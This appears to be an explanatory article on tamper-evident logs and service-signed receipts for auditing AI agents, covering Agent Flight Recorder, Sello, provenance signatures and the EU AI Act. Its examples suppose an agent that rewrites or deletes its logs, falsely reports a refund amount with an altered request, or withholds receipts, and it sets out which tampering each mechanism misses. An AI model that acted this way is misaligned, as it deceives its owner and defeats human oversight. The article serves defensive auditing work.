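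Under forward integrity, an attacker who takes control of a machine after it has written log entry 1,000 can delete entries 900 to 1,000 but can't forge replacements, so the machine's owner will see the log jump from 899 to 1,001. He could instead end the log at 899, which the owner would notice only if she knew that the machine had kept working. He can write whatever he likes from entry 1,001 onwards. Forward integrity therefore protects records written before an AI agent gained control of the machine, and gives no protection if the agent controlled it from the start.

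### Publishing the fingerprint

Someone still has to keep the latest fingerprint. If the company that runs the agent keeps it, the company can replace the log and the fingerprint together. It can also keep two logs, each a valid chain, and show one to its client and the other to a regulator.

A *transparency log* is a public record that accepts new entries but is designed to reveal any change to old ones. Its operator regularly publishes one fingerprint for the whole log. Independent *witnesses* check that each new version only adds to the previous one, then sign its fingerprint. The operator would need the witnesses' help to remove an entry or to show different histories to different readers. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that identify websites.

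The single fingerprint comes from a structure called a *Merkle tree*. Software calculates a fingerprint for each entry, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one remains. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million, the operator needs to supply only about 20 fingerprints, one for each level of the tree. The reader uses them to recalculate the top fingerprint.

Agent Flight Recorder arranges each group of 100 events in a tree and publishes one 32-byte fingerprint per group on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested four kinds of tampering as they added each layer.

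| Protection | Edits exposed | Deletions exposed | Reordering exposed | Second version of the log exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain and Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain, trees and publication | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These tests confirm that the program behaves as expected from the mathematics. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform against a skilled attacker, because the researchers chose the attacks themselves and assumed that the person checking had the necessary records.

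The system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Bindschaedler and colleagues also measured how much computation 100 publications required on a test network. From this they estimated that publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Both estimates depend on assumed fees, and actual fees change constantly.

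Publishing more often costs more but gives an intruder less time to rewrite events. If an agent takes one action per second, an intruder could still rewrite up to 100 seconds of events with groups of 100. Groups of ten cut this to ten seconds and raise the estimated cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

Publication also limits backdating. A fingerprint published on Monday proves that the entries it covers existed by Monday, so nobody can add one to that group on Tuesday. It doesn't prove that the entries were written soon after the events they record.

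### Who should sign

All these tools preserve the first version of a record, even if it is false. Agent Flight Recorder belongs to the *operator*, whoever runs the agent, so a dishonest operator could alter each event before recording it and then publish valid fingerprints of the false log. Bindschaedler and colleagues also say they did not aim for completeness, so an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. They suggest running the recorder on protected hardware that can prove which program it is running, but they haven't built this.

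In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) argues that the service receiving an agent's request should sign the record. Auditors follow the same principle when they ask a bank, rather than its customer, to confirm a balance.

| Who signs | What a valid signature establishes | Who could sign a false record | Examples that Figuera discusses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent made this statement | The agent | Agent Passport System |
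| The operator | The operator's software produced this record | The operator, or an agent that takes over its software | Agent Receipts, Pipelock, AgentROA |
| The service | The service made this statement about a request | The service | Sello |

Figuera, who designed Sello, scores seven rival systems as lacking signatures by the receiving service. That score doesn't fit his description of one of them, Signet, in which the server that receives a request signs a receipt for its response with its own key. Sello's combination of such signatures with encryption and a public log is a stronger reason to call it new than the signatures alone.

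### How Sello works

In the refund example, the shop owns the agent and the payment company is the service. The following steps would produce a Sello receipt for the $250 refund.

1. The shop gives the agent a token, a digital pass that it must show to the payment company. The token contains the shop's public encryption key. Its issuer signs it, so the agent can't swap in a different key.
2. The agent shows the token and requests a $250 refund.
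3. The payment company checks the token, then makes or refuses the refund.
4. The company writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and fingerprints of the request and the response.
5. It encrypts the receipt so that only the shop can read it, and signs the encrypted version with its own private key.
6. It sends this to a public transparency log, which returns proof that the receipt is there.
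7. Later, the shop searches the log for receipts that carry the fingerprint of its token.
8. For each one, the shop checks the log's proof, looks up the payment company's public key in a registry, verifies the signature, and decrypts the receipt.

The agent never holds a key that could produce a receipt. The receipt contains only a fingerprint of the request, so the shop can't read the amount from it, but the shop can use it to check the agent's report. If the agent falsely reports a $25 refund and supplies an altered copy of the request, the shop can calculate the copy's fingerprint and see that it doesn't match the one in the receipt.

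Figuera assumes that an attacker may control the agent, its operator and the network between them, but doesn't have the private keys of the services or the shop. He also assumes that at least one of the services is honest. The shop also has to trust the registry's maintainers, because if they listed a false key for the payment company, forged receipts would look valid.

Each receipt takes up 467 bytes. In his tests, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and the owner took about 0.28 milliseconds to check a single one. Bulk checking took about 0.32 milliseconds per receipt, or roughly 32 seconds for 100,000. He ran the tests on a laptop with a simulated log and no outside service, so the times exclude network delays.

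Figuera gives an informal argument for Sello's security and did not test it against attackers. His argument that an agent can't forge or alter a receipt is strong because it relies on standard signatures that cryptographers have studied for years. His suggestions for handling dishonest services and missing receipts are much less developed.

Sello handles stolen keys more carefully. Suppose a thief copies the payment company's key on 3 March and the company revokes it as of 10 March. Sello rejects every receipt signed with that key that reached the log on or after 10 March, whatever date the receipt bears, so the thief can't forge a receipt on 12 March and date it 1 March. Any forgeries he logged between 3 and 9 March still pass, though. The company could set the revocation at 3 March instead, but that would also invalidate a week of genuine receipts. Key theft is a realistic danger with AI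 agents, since those in the Hugging Face attack had collected login credentials.

### What a valid record can still miss

The table shows how each mechanism deals with the four kinds of tampering, assuming that nobody has stolen the signing key.

| Mechanism | Invention | Alteration | Backdating | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature by the service | Only the service can invent a receipt | Exposed | Possible for the service | Not exposed |
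| Hash chain, with the last fingerprint stored elsewhere | Exposed among older entries, possible for new ones | Exposed | Exposed among older entries | Exposed |
| Key replaced after every entry | Exposed before the break-in, possible afterwards | Exposed before the break-in | Exposed before the break-in | Exposed before the break-in, except at the end of the log |
| Public log with witnesses | Possible, because the log doesn't check whether entries are true | Exposed | The log's own date limits it | Exposed once the entry is in the log |

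None of them shows whether a statement is true. If the agent falsely tells the payment company that a customer's parcel never arrived, a signed copy of the request is hard evidence that the agent made it, but only soft information about whether the parcel arrived.

An action may also produce no receipt, as when an agent deletes a file on its own machine or uses a service that doesn't issue receipts. Figuera acknowledges that an owner who finds nothing in the log can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted somewhere else. He suggests having certain services send the owner a signal at regular intervals, so that a missing signal would be suspicious. He hasn't built this, and the operator might be able to block the signals. Even if they arrived, they wouldn't show what the agent did elsewhere.

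A dishonest service can sign a receipt for a refund that never happened. The owner can compare the receipt with records from other parties, such as the customer's bank, but this won't help if those parties are working with the service. A service could also sign an old event again as if it were new. Sello counts two receipts as one event if they match in every main detail, including the time to the nearest second. A service can get around this rule by changing the time, and the rule would also count two genuine, identical refunds in the same second as one.

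Finally, the log's operator may return only some of the matching receipts. If 20 exist and the shop receives 10, all 10 still pass every check. The shop could download the whole log and search it, or have services send their receipts to several logs. It could also require the operator to sign a statement that the list is complete. An operator who then left receipts out would be making a false statement, as the contractor did when he labeled his partial folder "all inspection results".

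### A hundred receipts with three missing

Suppose the payment company numbers the shop's receipts in order and signs each receipt, including its number. The agent delivers receipts 1 to 100 except 23, 58 and 91. As with the inspector's numbered certificates, the agent can't close the gaps without altering the receipts, which would invalidate the company's signatures.

The shop knows that the three missing receipts exist, though not what they contain. In terms of Dye's model, the probability p that evidence exists is 1 for each missing number, so the gaps are informative.

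If the agent could easily supply the receipts, the shop can assume the worst about all three refunds. The payment company limits each refund to $500, so the worst case is $1,500 in improper refunds.

Receipts can also go missing by accident, so the shop needs to estimate how often. Suppose 4% of refunds break the rules, the agent hides the receipts for half of those, and 1% of the remaining receipts get lost. Out of 100 receipts, the shop should expect about two to be hidden and one to be lost. A missing receipt has a 68% chance of being for an improper refund, compared with 4% for refunds in general. Instead of relying on this estimate, the shop can ask the payment company for numbers 23, 58 and 91.

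Without the numbers, the shop would have 97 valid receipts and no sign that any others existed. Even with the numbers, it can't detect receipts missing from the end. If the agent withholds numbers 98, 99 and 100, the rest look like a complete set of 97. To detect this, the shop needs an outside count, such as the number of receipts the payment company issued that month, or a sum to check the receipts against, such as the money that left its bank account. The payment company must also number each client's receipts separately. If all its clients shared one sequence, every client would see gaps even when no receipts had been withheld.

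Sello's standard receipt has no serial number, although services can add their own fields. A serial number would be easy to add and would also help with incomplete searches, since a log that returned only 10 of 20 receipts would usually leave visible gaps in the numbering. But each service would number its receipts separately, so the payment company's numbers would not reveal that the agent had also used a service the shop had never heard of.

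### When most honest records are signed

Wider use of signatures makes signed records easier to trust, but it also makes unsigned records less credible, even when they are genuine. For example, some cameras and editing programs now attach a signed history to photographs and videos, using a standard called C2PA.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, calculate how far a viewer should trust a political recording that has no signature but has passed a detector for AI-generated fakes. Let π be the share of recordings that are fake, and c the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature. The detector catches a share s of fakes and wrongly flags a share f of genuine recordings. If forgers can't produce valid signatures, the probability that the recording is genuine is

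(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

The numerator is the share of all recordings that are genuine, unsigned and not flagged by the detector. The second term in the denominator is the share that are fakes the detector missed. The middle column shows the formula's results with 30% fakes and a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. The last column applies the formula without a detector.

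| Genuine recordings with a signature | Chance that an unsigned recording is genuine, with a detector | Without a detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 70% |
| 50% | 92% | 54% |
| 90% | 69% | 19% |

The credibility of a real recording made on an old phone can fall from 96% to 69% because other people bought newer phones. Darapaneni and colleagues regard this as the way signatures work, since it pressures people to sign, but it also hurts anyone who can't. WITNESS's *Tomorrow's great digital divide* (2025) argues that people shouldn't automatically discredit content that lacks a verifiable history. The calculation supports that view, because even at 90% coverage the unsigned recording is more likely to be genuine than fake if the detector works this well.

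These figures come from assumed values, and the right value of c may be far lower than the share of recordings that start out signed. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) reports verifying the signed history of 99.8% of unmodified files, but of none after ordinary processing, such as the re-encoding that social platforms do, because the processing had stripped the history out. If cameras sign 90% of genuine recordings but two-thirds of those lose their signatures on the way to the viewer, c is 30%. With the same detector, an unsigned recording is then 94% likely to be genuine, and a viewer who assumed 90% coverage would be far too suspicious of it.

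A hidden watermark can reduce such losses. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests using one to lead a viewer to a signed history stored elsewhere, since a watermark can survive some processing that removes an attached history.

If nearly every service issued signed receipts, an agent that reported a purchase without one would look suspicious, even if the supplier was just a small firm that hadn't installed the software. A principal should therefore find out which services issue receipts before drawing conclusions from a missing one.

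### How people read the marks

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants confused the credibility of an image with the credibility of the information about its origin. The 595 participants, from the United States and Britain, judged social media posts that included this information. It often made them doubt deceptive images, as intended, but when it was incomplete or invalid, some of them also disbelieved honest images.

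A missing mark can also make people more trusting, depending on what the mark certifies. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed people in Germany images in the style of Instagram posts and labeled some as AI-generated. The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of those images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabeled images by about a fifth as much. A missing label is mild evidence that an image is real only if most AI images carry one.

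Even valid marks can encourage false confidence. A phone that signs pictures offline may protect its key less well than a secure server does, yet both signatures can pass the same check. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends that software show a file's origin in a way that discourages people from relying too much on low-security signatures. The shop faces a similar risk if its software puts a green tick beside every valid receipt. The tick would mean that the payment company signed the receipt, but a busy manager might think it means the refund was justified.

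### Privacy and the problem of adoption

A public log can expose information even when its entries are encrypted. Anyone can see the token's fingerprint on a Sello receipt and which service signed it. Without knowing who held a token, an observer could count how often the holder used the payment company and see which other services the holder used. Anyone who obtained the token itself could find all its receipts. If the shop lost its private decryption key, it could never read its old receipts again.

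Agent Flight Recorder stores the content of events off the blockchain and encrypts each event with a different key, so the operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. But each group of events has a master key that generates all of the group's keys, and an auditor who obtained it could read the whole group. Permanent records are also hard to reconcile with laws that give people a right to have personal data erased. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest destroying the keys so that nobody can read the data, but they don't claim that this would satisfy the law.

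Getting services to issue receipts may be harder than any of the technical problems. In May 2026 Figuera reported that no service had adopted Sello and that none had a reason to. The payment company would do the extra work, while the shop would get most of the benefit. He suggests that payment systems could settle only transactions that come with receipts, or that customers might pay more for services that issue them. Once most services had joined, unsigned records would become less credible, which would put pressure on the rest to join, but this gives the first few services little reason to start.

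### What European law requires

Figuera also suggests regulation and points to the logging duties in the European Union's AI Act. These apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring. A simple refund agent would probably fall outside it.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems or put their names on them, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Other laws, such as those on personal data, can change these periods.

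The duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

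The three articles require companies to create logs and keep them, but not to make them tamper-evident. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't prescribe any cryptographic protection. Rewriting a log would seem to breach the duty to keep it, but a company can comply with all three articles using a log that could be rewritten without anyone being able to tell. Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the company's control, so they don't require anyone to collect receipts from the outside services that an agent uses.
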